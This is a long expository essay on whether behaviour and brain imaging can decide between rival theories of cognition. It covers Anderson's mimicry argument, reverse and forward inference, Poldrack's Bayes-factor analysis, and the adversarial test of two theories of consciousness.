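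Opening the skull also gives a limit on size, since a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but this limit is too large to be useful in Moore's kind of experiment. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, the brain would have 2 to the power of 86 billion possible states. But engineers work out an unfamiliar chip by opening it and tracing the circuits, not by trying every input. So although Moore's theorem is a good reason not to infer the brain's mechanism from behaviour alone, it is a poor reason to give up on neuroscience. How much the theorem counts against imaging depends on how much of that mechanism a scan reveals.

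### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people store visual images in a picture-like form or as abstract statements. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), the psychologist John Anderson argued that behaviour could not settle the question, because experiments can test a representation only together with the processes that use it. A theorist can make up for a change in one by changing the other.

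His main example was an experiment in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. The further the letter was from upright, the longer they took. This looks like good evidence that people rotate a mental picture, and a picture model easily explains the result. The model represents the letter as a grid of 1s and 0s, rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored copy.

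The rival model stores an R as a list of statements instead of a picture. The statements give the length of each stroke, the angles between strokes, and the directions of the main points from the letter's centre. At each step, the model changes those directions by a small angle. If each step in both models covers 10 degrees and takes 50 milliseconds, both need 600 milliseconds to straighten a letter tilted by 120 degrees.

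Anderson then gave a general recipe for constructing such rivals. Any theory of this kind has an encoding process E, which turns a stimulus into an internal representation, a process T, which transforms that representation, and a decoding process D, which produces the response. Let f be a translation from the first theory's representations into the second's, and f⁻¹ the translation back. The rival theory's processes, marked with a star, are

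- E\* = f ∘ E
- T\* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹
- D\* = D ∘ f⁻¹

where the operation on the right comes first. When the rival runs all three in order, each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, and what remains is D ∘ T ∘ E, the original theory. The two theories go through matching internal steps and give the same response to every stimulus.

The recipe works only if the translation is one-to-one, so that the rival preserves every distinction the original makes, and computable in both directions. To match reaction times, each step of the rival must also take as long as the corresponding step of the original. A rival that actually translated back and forth at every step would have to do so very quickly. Anderson thought that nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out, and that in practice a simpler process, such as changing an angle, usually produces the same result.

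### Replies to Anderson

In an early objection, *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Frederick Hayes-Roth (1978) argued that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He listed five fallacies, one of which was the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of the rival theories. Real theories often differ in what information they keep. A list of statements can record that a pawn is near the corner of a chessboard without recording which square it is on, while a picture of the board has to put it on a particular square. Nobody can recover the picture from such a list, so Anderson's recipe doesn't apply, and the two theories predict different mistakes when people recall the board. This is a fair limit on Anderson's argument, because he proved that a theory has possible mimics, but the theories psychologists actually defend may not mimic each other.

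Zenon Pylyshyn, who had defended abstract statements in the imagery debate, also rejected Anderson's conclusion, and he restated his reply in a talk, *Rules and Representations* (Pylyshyn, 1988). Physicists can write the laws of planetary motion in Newton's form or Hamilton's without arguing about which is correct, because neither notation is a claim about what is inside a planet. But a theory of cognition is a claim about what goes on inside a person. Pylyshyn therefore distinguished weak equivalence, where two theories give the same outputs for the same inputs, from strong equivalence, where they also arrive at the outputs in the same way. He added that a question isn't unanswerable merely because there could be a rival theory nobody has formulated.

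According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, if two programs behave identically, only indirect evidence about the states between input and output can favour one of them. In Pylyshyn's view, the main kind is evidence about the relative complexity of different tasks. Suppose two theories predict the same reaction times, but in one the times are calculated from an equation, while in the other they follow from the number of operations performed. Pylyshyn argued that psychologists would prefer the second because it connects the times to the process.

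This rules out crude mimics, but Anderson's rival model also gets its times from the number of operations. Pylyshyn could object that a program can change an angle from 120 degrees to zero in one step, so the small steps are arbitrary. Anderson's answer was that the picture model's small steps are just as arbitrary, since a computer can also turn a grid by 120 degrees in one step. To choose between the models, researchers would need independent evidence about which basic operations the mind has and how long each takes. Pylyshyn called this fixed machinery the functional architecture. Knowing more about it leaves theorists less freedom to choose whatever processes make a favoured representation fit.

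Anderson and Pylyshyn also disagreed about what a theory of cognition is for. Anderson was willing to say that the distinction between two models becomes almost meaningless when their operations match perfectly. Pylyshyn thought the difference was a fact about the mind that a good theory should get right. If Anderson is correct, the question of which model is right matters less than it seems, since no prediction anyone wants to make depends on it. But then the surviving theory explains less than it seemed to, because it no longer specifies which of the two mechanisms is real.

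Anderson thought theories of cognition could still be tested despite his argument. Data can show that a model is wrong, and any model that mimics it is then wrong too. In 1978 he knew of no model that accounted for all the results on imagery, so he considered it more useful to build one than to argue over whether it was unique.

He also thought efficiency might help show whether people use one kind of representation or two. Some experiments suggested that extra complexity slowed people down when they compared verbal material but not when they compared shapes. A theory with a single kind of representation could reproduce this result only by supposing that the mind deliberately works slowly on words, which he found "outrageously inefficient". But evidence for two kinds of representation would not show that one was a picture and the other a sentence.

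### What looking into the brain could add

Anderson made an exception for "decisive physiological data". He thought that if someone opened the brain and found a grid of activity on its surface matching the picture of an object, it would be unreasonable to keep doubting that the brain held a picture. He didn't expect this to happen. The physiological evidence of the time was indirect, and he thought interpreting it required riskier chains of inference than interpreting behaviour.

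His example was the evidence that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones. Supporters of mental pictures cited it, but the same difference would appear if the brain stored everything as statements and kept those about visual things on the right. It would also appear if the brain had procedures for spatial tasks on one side and for verbal tasks on the other, all working on the same kind of statement.

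Brain scans have the same problem. Neither the grid model nor the statement model includes anything about blood oxygen, so a map of active regions can rule one out only if researchers also assume what a grid or a list would look like in brain tissue. Anderson's recipe doesn't guarantee that a rival can match both the behaviour and the physiology, because a translation that works in theory may need circuits the brain doesn't have. Researchers can rule out a model this way only if they can see enough of the circuit.

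### How much a sum conceals

Uttal doubted that brain scans could lead to a valid theory of cognition, because they pool the activity of many neurons and lose the states of individual ones. A small example shows how different combinations of neuron states can produce the same pooled signal.

Take eight neurons, each either on or off, and an instrument that reports only how many are on. A reading of 8 fits just one pattern, but a reading of 4 fits every way of choosing four neurons out of eight:

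8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

With a hundred neurons, a reading of 50 active neurons fits about 10²⁹ patterns of activity. Human cortex has tens of thousands of neurons per cubic millimetre, so a cubic voxel three millimetres across that contains only cortex holds from several hundred thousand to over a million. If half of 600,000 neurons are active, the number of possible patterns has about 180,000 digits. Some scanners can record voxels less than a millimetre across, but even these pool the activity of many thousands of neurons.

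Most of the patterns counted in this calculation never occur, because neighbouring neurons influence one another. But the calculation also leaves out differences in how often and when neurons fire. The blood signal blurs several seconds of this activity together, so a few neurons firing often can give the same reading as many firing rarely.

A scan has many voxels, which reduces the ambiguity. Suppose the instrument divides the eight neurons into two voxels of four, and four neurons are on in total.

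| On in first voxel | On in second voxel | Patterns that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 36 |
| 1 | 3 | 16 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 |

The 70 patterns are now in five groups, and two of the groups contain only one pattern each. With more neurons, a group can still contain a very large number of patterns. If the instrument divides a hundred neurons into ten voxels of ten and detects five on in each, about 10²⁴ of the 10²⁹ patterns remain possible.

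Neurons in the visual cortex that prefer the same tilt of line are grouped in columns less than a millimetre wide, yet software can work out the tilt a person is looking at from differences between voxels several times that size. One explanation is that each voxel happens to contain slightly more neurons for some tilts than for others. Another is that the preference for tilts also varies gradually over larger stretches of cortex. The software would succeed in either case, so its success doesn't show which arrangement of neurons makes the signals differ between tilts.

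Whether the lost detail matters depends on the theories being tested. Gas pressure is the combined effect of an enormous number of molecules, and physicists have a good theory of it without knowing where any particular molecule is. Suppose one theory of subtraction predicts that borrowing turns on six of the eight neurons, and another predicts that it turns on only two. We can choose between them using the sum alone. If both predict that four neurons will be on, but different ones, the sum doesn't help. Uttal assumed that most theories worth testing predict the same sum and differ only in the pattern. He may be right, but the number of possible patterns doesn't show that he is.

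### Too many orderings of the visual areas

Better access to the brain's structure doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In 1991, Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen published a diagram of the macaque monkey's visual system that arranged 32 areas in levels, with those that receive input from the eyes at the bottom. They relied on experiments in which researchers inject a dye-like tracer into one area and see where it travels. The cortex has layers, and the layers in which a connection starts and ends indicate whether it runs up the hierarchy, down it or sideways. This evidence covered 318 of the 992 possible relationships between areas, counting each direction separately.

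Gaps in such evidence leave the order undetermined. If areas X and Y both lie above area Z, and nothing is known about how X and Y relate, X could be above Y, below it or level with it. With one area per level, 32 areas can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, and allowing areas to share a level adds more.

Hilgetag, O'Neill and Young (1996), in *Indeterminate organization of the visual system*, searched by computer for the orderings that broke the fewest anatomical rules. They found a great many that did equally well, so the published diagram was one choice among them. This ambiguity comes from the anatomical evidence about wiring, not from blood flow or pooled signals.

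Equally good orderings can still agree on many relationships between areas. If they all place area X below area Y, the evidence supports that relationship as well as it would if there were only one best ordering. A theory can therefore rely on that relationship, even if more evidence is needed to establish the exact position of every area.

Even a complete wiring diagram might not be enough to single out one explanation. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can read every connection and every unit's activity but still find more than one explanation that fits. The brain also has degeneracy, meaning that different parts or arrangements can produce the same function, so two people might use different circuits to subtract 19 from 47 correctly.

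### Underdetermination in other sciences

The usual reply to such arguments is that every science faces the same problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because a prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. When a prediction fails, logic doesn't determine whether to give up the hypothesis or one of those assumptions. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

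Astronomy shows how scientists cope with this. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune where the calculations had placed it. When Mercury also strayed, some astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without it. Logically, both proposals could save Newton's theory equally well, but astronomers could test each one by checking the other consequences an extra planet would have.

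If a brain scan doesn't show the difference predicted by a theory of how people subtract, a defender of the theory can explain the result in several ways. The volunteers may have used an unexpected strategy, the comparison task may have involved some subtraction too, or blood flow may not have reflected a real change in brain activity. Each explanation has further consequences. For example, if the problem was the comparison task, the predicted difference should appear when the task is replaced with one that involves no subtraction.

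Astronomy has this problem too, but Uttal could reasonably say that it is worse in brain imaging because scans are compatible with more theories than telescope observations are. A theory of how people subtract predicts the scanner's signal only when combined with assumptions about strategy, neural activity and blood flow, and researchers can adjust any of them. To find out how many more theories scans allow, researchers have to check case by case which of the rivals that anyone takes seriously a given result excludes.

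For example, people who subtract by counting down from the larger number should take much longer over 47 − 31 than over 47 − 12, because it needs 31 steps instead of 12, while people who handle tens and units separately should take about as long over each. If volunteers take about the same time over both sums, the simple counting theory is wrong for those volunteers, and so is every theory that Anderson's recipe could build to mimic it. The result doesn't show whether people picture the digits or say them silently, but it rules out a serious rival theory without a scanner. A scan could do the same if the two theories predicted different brain activity.

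## Can imaging results decide between rival theories of cognition?

Reaction times were enough to test the simple counting theory of subtraction. A scan would have been less useful, because the theory includes no claim about where in the brain the counting happens. The psychologist Mike Page argues in *What can’t functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* (2006) that most theories of cognition also include no claim about where in the brain a process happens.

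### Theories that predict nothing about the brain

Page points out that an experimenter could also record each volunteer's body temperature. Nobody would use it to choose between two theories of memory, because neither theory predicts anything about it. He thinks rival theories usually don't predict the location of brain activity either, so it can't help researchers choose between them.

Page asks readers to imagine a spreadsheet from a trusted colleague. One column lists every stage in a detailed theory of how people produce words, and the other gives the brain area responsible for each stage. The next day the colleague apologises that the columns were misaligned and sends a corrected version. Page thinks nobody would change their view of how people produce words. He is probably right if everyone already accepts the list of stages. But any psychologists who thought two of the stages were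 one process would want to know whether the corrected spreadsheet assigned both to the same brain area.

Page also worries that the activity may be a by-product. Psychologists disagree, for example, about whether a person reading the numeral 7 aloud has to think of the quantity before finding the word. The intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, seems to help represent quantities. If it became active during reading aloud, psychologists who think this step is unnecessary could still reply that the quantity comes to mind automatically and plays no part in finding the word. Page adds that the fMRI signal mainly reflects the input to a region and the processing within it, not its output. A region could therefore look active while other regions were suppressing it.

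His last argument is that most theories are too vague to predict a scan, and that any theory detailed enough to do so would probably also predict some difference in behaviour, which is cheaper to measure. The second claim is doubtful. Two theories can agree about every answer and reaction time measured so far but disagree about whether two tasks use the same process. That disagreement can lead them to predict different scans, even if neither theory fully describes the brain's wiring.

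### Coltheart's challenge

In 2006 the cognitive scientist Max Coltheart challenged neuroscientists to name one imaging result that gave good reason to prefer one psychological theory to another, even if it didn't prove either. Both theories had to be about the mind, with no mention of the brain, and one had to predict a pattern of brain activity while the other predicted its absence. Several researchers offered examples, and he rejected them.

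One came from Carlo Umiltà and concerned attention, which people can direct deliberately or which a sudden flash can capture. Umiltà compared the theory that one cognitive system controls both kinds of attention with the theory that two systems do. He argued that imaging favoured two systems because different brain networks were active. Coltheart replied that these were really theories about the brain, since replacing "cognitive system" with "brain system" would change nothing in Umiltà's paper.

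In *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*, the philosopher Adina Roskies (2009) argues that nobody could have met the challenge as Coltheart stated it. A purely psychological theory refers only to inputs, outputs and mental functions, so no prediction about a brain region can follow from it alone. Deriving one requires a **linking proposition**, an assumption that connects a statement about neural activity with a statement about a mental process. Roskies proposes that activity in different structures is evidence of different functions, and activity in the same structure is evidence of the same function. With this assumption, Umiltà's result does favour two systems. Because Coltheart had already accepted that function and structure are systematically related, she thinks he should accept some version of this assumption.

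Roskies acknowledges that her linking proposition has exceptions. The primary visual cortex contains many small modules that seem to perform the same computation on different parts of the visual field, so different places can share a function. One place can also have several functions. Researchers sometimes test for this by repeating one task until the response in a region weakens, then switching to another. If the response to the new task is also weak, the two tasks probably use the same neurons. She argues that the linking proposition only has to be right more often than not. This is enough to meet Coltheart's challenge, but it means no result can be stronger than the assumption behind it.

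Coltheart later moved closer to this position. In *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* (2013), he wrote that a cognitive theory can predict imaging results once someone adds explicit proposals about how cognition relates to the brain, and that everything then depends on how plausible those proposals are. He also warned against the **consistency fallacy**, which is treating data as support for a theory because they fit it, even though no possible result of the experiment would have counted against it.

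Coltheart's earlier reply about working memory, the ability to hold something in mind for a few seconds, shows what he meant. John Jonides and colleagues cited scans in which remembering words and remembering images activated different parts of the brain as evidence for separate memory systems. Coltheart objected that activity in the same parts would have been equally compatible with the theory. That is true of the theory by itself. But if the researchers had committed beforehand to Roskies's linking proposition, overlapping activity would have counted against separate systems, and there would have been no fallacy.

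Two other articles in the same journal took more favourable views. In *On the Relationship Between fMRI and Theories of Cognition*, John Wixted and Laura Mickes argued that imaging can inform a theory when researchers design the experiment to test that theory's predictions. Many studies instead ask what a region does, and their interpretation can be no better than the cognitive theory they take for granted. In *How fMRI Can Inform Cognitive Theories*, Mara Mather, John Cacioppo and Nancy Kanwisher listed four questions that scans can help to answer:

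- Does a mental function have brain regions specialised for it, or does it use general-purpose machinery?
- If a mental process has a known marker in the brain, does that process occur during some other task?
- How distinct are the brain's representations of different kinds of stimulus?
- Do two tasks use the same processing mechanisms or different ones?

None of these depends on knowing where in the brain a process happens, so Page's spreadsheet doesn't count against them. The last is close to the disagreement over attention.

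### Remembering and knowing

The neuroscientist Richard Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, worked out how a scan could answer questions of this kind. **Forward inference** uses different patterns of brain activity across tasks to choose between theories that disagree about the processes involved. It has three steps:

1. Find two conditions that involve different processes according to one theory but not according to its rival.
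2. Scan people in both conditions, and in a baseline condition for comparison.
3. If the patterns of activity differ in kind and not just in amount, count this in favour of the theory with different processes.

Henson's example is recognition memory. Volunteers study a list of words and later see those words mixed with new ones. For each word they recognise, they answer "Remember" if they recall some detail of seeing it before, or "Know" if it only feels familiar. Dual-process theories hold that recollection and familiarity are two forms of memory, and that the two answers draw on them to different degrees. Single-process theories hold that every word has a memory strength on a single scale, and that a person says "Know" if the strength passes one cutoff and "Remember" if it passes a higher one. Behavioural experiments had not settled which kind of theory is right.

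Different maps for the two answers would not be enough, because a region can fall just short of the statistical threshold in one condition and just pass it in the other. Henson's criteria require a pattern more like this one, which uses invented levels of activity:

| | New word (baseline) | Know | Remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Region 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Activity can't simply rise with memory strength in both regions, because region 1 would then imply that remembered words have stronger memories than known words, and region 2 would imply the opposite. Activity in region 2 can't fall as memory strength rises either, because it would then be highest for new words, which have the weakest memories. A stronger blood vessel response in one region than in another can't by itself explain the crossover, because it could enlarge a difference between conditions but not reverse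 it.

In 1999 Henson and colleagues found a difference that seemed to meet these criteria. The posterior cingulate, towards the back of the brain, was more active for "Remember" than for "Know", while an area in the right frontal lobe was more active for "Know". Both areas were more active for at least one of these answers than for new words. The result appeared to favour dual-process theories.

A single-process theory can still explain the pattern if activity in region 2 is highest at middling memory strengths. This is plausible because words close to the cutoff are hard to judge, and people may check them more carefully. Henson's team tested this by asking volunteers whether each word was old or new and how confident they were. Right frontal activity was highest when confidence was low, whether the answer was "old" or "new", so it seemed to reflect checking rather than memory strength.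 The posterior cingulate was again most active for words that people confidently called old. A theory with one scale of memory strength, plus extra checking near the cutoff, could now explain both experiments.

Page thinks the original argument was even weaker than this. Wayne Donaldson, a single-process theorist, denied only that recollection determines whether people answer "Remember" or "Know", not that they recollect details. Evidence of recollection in the brain would therefore not count against his view. Henson agrees that the two experiments don't settle the debate, but he cites later studies in which differences between recollection and familiarity remained after researchers controlled for decision processes. He considers these studies generally favourable to dual-process theories.

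Still, the episode is a reasonable defence of imaging. The first experiment ruled out theories in which the two answers differ only in memory strength and activity in both regions rises or falls steadily with that strength. The second favoured a specific explanation that nobody had needed before. Henson contrasts this with the common complaint that one condition was just "more difficult" than the other, which is weak until someone can vary difficulty while keeping the process of interest constant.

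### The same process in two places, and results that show no difference

Forward inference needs its own linking proposition, that a single process doesn't use different regions in different conditions of the same experiment. Page offers hearing as a counterexample, since high and low notes activate different parts of the auditory cortex, but few psychologists would conclude that people detect them by different processes. Henson has replied that detecting high notes and detecting low notes could count as two functions. Page answers that the functions would then be different by definition, and the scan would add nothing. Page's argument is stronger. The assumption is safer for large, widely separated regions than for neighbouring patches of a cortical map, but there is no general rule for how far apart two regions have to be for it to hold.

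Forward inference is also asymmetrical. A difference in brain activity supports the theory with two processes, but finding no difference doesn't refute it, since the scanner may have missed one. Page concludes that no imaging result could, even in principle, contradict a theory that predicts two functions. If so, supporters of such theories would always risk committing the consistency fallacy.

This is correct about strict refutation but not about evidence. Suppose an experiment has a 60% chance of finding a difference if there are two processes, and a 10% chance, through noise or a faulty assumption, if there is only one. Someone who starts out undecided should put the probability of two processes at 86% if the experiment finds a difference, and at 31% if it doesn't. If the experiment would instead detect a real difference 95% of the time, finding none should lower the probability to about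 5%. A null result can therefore count heavily against a theory, but only if the researchers can show that their experiment would probably have detected the effect.

### Working backwards from a region to a process

Many imaging studies use **reverse inference**, inferring that a mental process took place because a certain brain region was active. A 2007 newspaper article used it to interpret scans of voters looking at pictures of American presidential candidates, citing activity in the insula as evidence that people who disliked John Edwards felt disgust. But the insula is active in many tasks that have nothing to do with disgust. Poldrack later used the article's claim about disgust and similar claims as examples in *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*.

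Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), showed how to measure the strength of such an inference. As a deduction it is invalid, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet. It can still raise the probability that the process occurred, by an amount that depends on how selective the region is. For a process L and activity A, the expanded form of Bayes' rule is

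P(L | A) = P(A | L) × P(L) / [P(A | L) × P(L) + P(A | not L) × P(not L)]

Poldrack tested how well activity in Broca's area, part of the left frontal lobe, indicates language processing. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons between experimental conditions, and counted how many reported activity within a cube 20 millimetres wide.

| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
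| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The cube was active in 166 of the 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of the 2,353 others, or 8.5%. For someone who begins by thinking that a task is equally likely to involve language or not, activity there raises the probability of language to

0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

The odds rise from even to about 2.3 to 1. Statisticians call this multiplier the Bayes factor, and by a common convention a value between 1 and 3 is weak evidence. The result also depends on the starting probability. If there was only a 10% chance that the task involved language, activity in Broca's area raises it to about 20%, so inferring that the task involved language would still probably be wrong.

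A smaller region can be more selective. A 4-millimetre cube gave a Bayes factor of 4.5, which counts as moderate evidence, while a 40-millimetre cube gave 1.7. Researchers who refer to "Broca's area" often mean a region larger than Poldrack's 20-millimetre cube. The accuracy of his figures also depends on the database, which reflects what researchers chose to study and which results they reported. Even so, the calculation lets sceptics and supporters argue about something more specific than whether reverse inference is legitimate.

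### Databases and pattern classifiers

Larger databases have made selectivity easier to estimate. Neurosynth, which Tal Yarkoni and colleagues introduced in 2011, automatically collects the locations of activity from thousands of articles, along with the words in them. A researcher can look up a place in the brain and see which topics are associated with it. But the words in an article may not show which mental process was studied. An article that often uses "memory" may be about recollection, familiarity or holding a phone number in mind. Poldrack had already complained that BrainMap's categories were too coarse, and a bigger database doesn't fix this by itself. The problem is similar to Uttal's complaint that mental terms are ill-defined.

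Pattern classifiers improve on single regions by combining evidence. Three independent signs with a Bayes factor of 2.3 each would together give a factor of about 12, which counts as strong evidence. Brain regions are rarely independent, but a pattern across many of them can still be much more selective than any one. In 2009 Poldrack and two colleagues trained a classifier on scans of people doing eight different tasks. It identified the task about 80% of the time from scans of people it had not been trained on, compared with about 13% for guessing.

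This is an impressive result, but the classifier identified only which task the person was doing. To conclude that the person was using a particular process, we would still need a theory of which processes the task involves. A classifier with eight options will also assign data from a ninth task to one of those eight.

The more recent *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* comes closer to testing theories. It used expert judgements of which processes each task involves to train a model, which learned how much each process contributes to activity across the brain and then predicted the map for a task it hadn't seen. Accuracy varied, but for some tasks the predictions accounted for nearly all the variation that any model could explain. The paper also gives a good answer to Page, which is that theories of cognition rarely predict where activity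 will occur, but nearly always predict which tasks share processes, and so which maps should look alike. If subtraction and reading numerals aloud both involve thinking of quantities according to one theory, but only subtraction does according to another, we can compare how well each list of processes predicts new maps.

### Moral dilemmas in the scanner

One of the best-known uses of reverse inference comes from research on moral judgement. In 2001 the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people as they considered dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you pull a lever that diverts it towards one other worker. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. People approve of pulling the lever more often than of pushing the man. Greene thought that pushing the man provokes an emotional reaction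 that pulling the lever doesn't. He later developed this idea into a dual-process theory, in which a fast emotional process tends to make people reject the killing and a slower reasoning process tends to make them favour saving more lives.

Dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, posterior cingulate and angular gyrus, which the team described as associated with emotion. Dilemmas like the lever produced more activity in areas associated with working memory. People were also slower to approve of pushing than to reject it, as if they had to overcome an emotional reaction. Poldrack presented this in 2006 as an example of how to strengthen a reverse inference with evidence from behaviour.

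Both the reaction-time evidence and the imaging evidence have since been challenged. In 2009 Coltheart and three colleagues reanalysed the reaction times and found that the effect depended on a few dilemmas in which almost everyone rejected the action. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that the imaging evidence is no stronger. Researchers now place several of the "emotional" areas in the default mode network, which is active when people let their minds wander. A more recent study they cite linked activity in that network to how much detail people were holding in mind, not to the emotional tone of the experience. Colin Klein, the philosopher who questioned the coloured maps, called the imaging evidence "an extremely weak test" of the theory, because the regions take part in so many other processes.

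Quinlan and Cohen also accuse the theory's supporters of explaining away awkward results. In 2004, for example, Greene's team found that activity in an area they had associated with emotion accompanied decisions to save more lives, the opposite of what a simple version of the theory would predict. They said the finding challenged an overly simple view but did not necessarily undermine the theory. This looks like the consistency fallacy, since it is hard to tell which pattern of activity would have counted against the theory.

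Their other main objection is to how researchers label answers. If a person says it is right to push the man, researchers usually call this a "utilitarian" judgement and look for the brain activity behind it. But the person might have answered at random, made a mistake, or reasoned in some third way. An experiment that assumes there are only two processes, and that each always leads to one particular answer, can't show that there are two.

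This doesn't mean that the dual-process theory is false, and Cohen has helped develop a rival account of how people value lives, so he is not a neutral critic. Revising a theory after a surprise can also be good science if the revision makes a new prediction that could fail, as it did when astronomers predicted Neptune. Quinlan and Cohen argue convincingly that the scans gave the theory more credibility than they should have, because they would have meant little if researchers hadn't used the theory to interpret them.

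### Two theories of consciousness

If theorists can easily explain away awkward results, an obvious remedy is to make them say beforehand which results would count against their theories. The Cogitate Consortium did this for two theories of consciousness. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), who included leading supporters of both theories, published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Nature*, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

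According to **global neuronal workspace theory**, a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suddenly amplifies the information and broadcasts it widely. Its supporters call this amplification "ignition". According to **integrated information theory**, consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself as a whole, and in humans the relevant network is probably mostly at the back of the cortex.

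The team showed volunteers clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and from one of three angles. Volunteers pressed a button when they saw particular targets, and the main analyses of timing used pictures from categories that were irrelevant to the task at that moment. This helped separate seeing a picture from responding to it. Of the 256 participants, 120 had fMRI, 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. For fMRI and MEG, they used a third of the usable data to settle the methods and the rest to test the predictions.

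| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| **Integrated information:** the back of the cortex carries the most information about the picture, and adding prefrontal signals doesn't improve decoding | Supported |
| **Integrated information:** activity at the back of the cortex lasts as long as the picture | Passed the agreed test, but information about the angle of faces faded |
| **Integrated information:** visual areas stay synchronised while the picture is visible | Failed |
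| **Workspace:** the prefrontal cortex carries information about what the person sees | Found for category, mostly absent for angle, absent for identity |
| **Workspace:** the prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Found on appearance, not on disappearance |
| **Workspace:** the prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with visual areas | Not supported on the measure chosen in advance, but partly supported on another |

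The missing response at the end of the picture is the most informative failure, because it comes with the checks a null result needs before it can count against a theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis, although more than a hundred responded when a picture appeared. The same analysis could detect the pattern, since it did so at ten electrodes in visual areas. A less restricted search found one prefrontal electrode with a similar pattern, but it responded too early.

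The failure for integrated information theory is less clear, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the team looked for lasting synchrony, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Its successes are also limited as evidence. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the picture did, and under the agreed rules, the theory passed if information about any one feature lasted. Several other theories also predict that the back of the cortex matters most. The theory's supporters had not treated the decoding result as a critical test, because information that an outside observer can decode is different from the information a network has for itself.

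Both sides kept their theories. Supporters of integrated information theory stressed the results from the back of the cortex and attributed the missing synchrony to having too few electrodes. Supporters of the workspace stressed the brief prefrontal response to each new picture, and questioned whether volunteers had been conscious of the picture disappearing, since they had no reason to watch for it. Ferrante and colleagues found the lack of a response to the disappearance especially surprising, because the person's experience clearly changes when a picture gives way to a blank screen. They declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace supporters have since published their own reading of the data, and argues that the more important lesson is about the measurements rather than the theories.

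The collaboration tested each theory only in combination with claims about where and when its mechanism operates in the brain. A theorist can give up those claims and keep the theory's mathematical or computational core, but giving them up is still a real loss to the theory. If people are conscious of a picture disappearing but the prefrontal cortex doesn't ignite, then ignition there isn't necessary for every change in experience. Recording the brain can therefore count against a claim of necessity without any intervention, as long as the recording is sensitive enough and the person really had the experience.

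Brain imaging deserves only part of the credit for this evidence. The fMRI signal is too slow to separate the start of a picture from its end a second later, so the evidence on timing came mainly from electrodes inside the skull. fMRI covered the whole cortex, which the electrodes did not. It also showed that an area selective for faces was more strongly connected with both early visual areas and part of the frontal lobe when people saw faces than when they saw objects, which is consistent with both theories. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* confirms that each method used different volunteers, so nobody can check the fast and slow signals against each other in the same brain.

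None of the three methods recorded individual neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record individual neurons in many more parts of the brain than they can in patients.

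## Why does a resemblance between neural activity and a mental process not explain it?

Researchers who record individual neurons avoid the pooling that Uttal criticized, and they sometimes find activity that closely resembles an experience or a mental process. Cells in the eye may fire most where a person sees a bright stripe, or a neuron's firing rate may rise while a monkey makes a decision. In *Linking Propositions* (1984), the vision scientist Davida Teller examined the tempting inference that neural activity produces the experience or decision it resembles. Noe and Thompson reprinted the paper in their anthology *Vision and Mind* (2002).

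### Five ways to link neurons and experience

To draw conclusions about experience from neural activity, a researcher needs a linking proposition, like the one Roskies used to answer Coltheart. Early perception researchers treated these propositions as axioms. In 1896 G. E. Müller held that equal sensations accompany equal brain processes, that similar sensations accompany similar processes, and vice versa. He couldn't observe the processes, so he used the axioms to infer them from sensations.

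The physiologist Giles Brindley was much stricter. In 1960 he accepted only one general link. He held that if two stimuli send physically indistinguishable signals from the sense organs to the brain, the person's sensations will be indistinguishable too. For example, two lights that have identical effects on the three kinds of cone in the eye must look the same, as Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013) explain in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*. So if a person can tell two lights apart, the signals must differ. But two lights that look the same may still affect the cones differently, because later stages can lose the difference.

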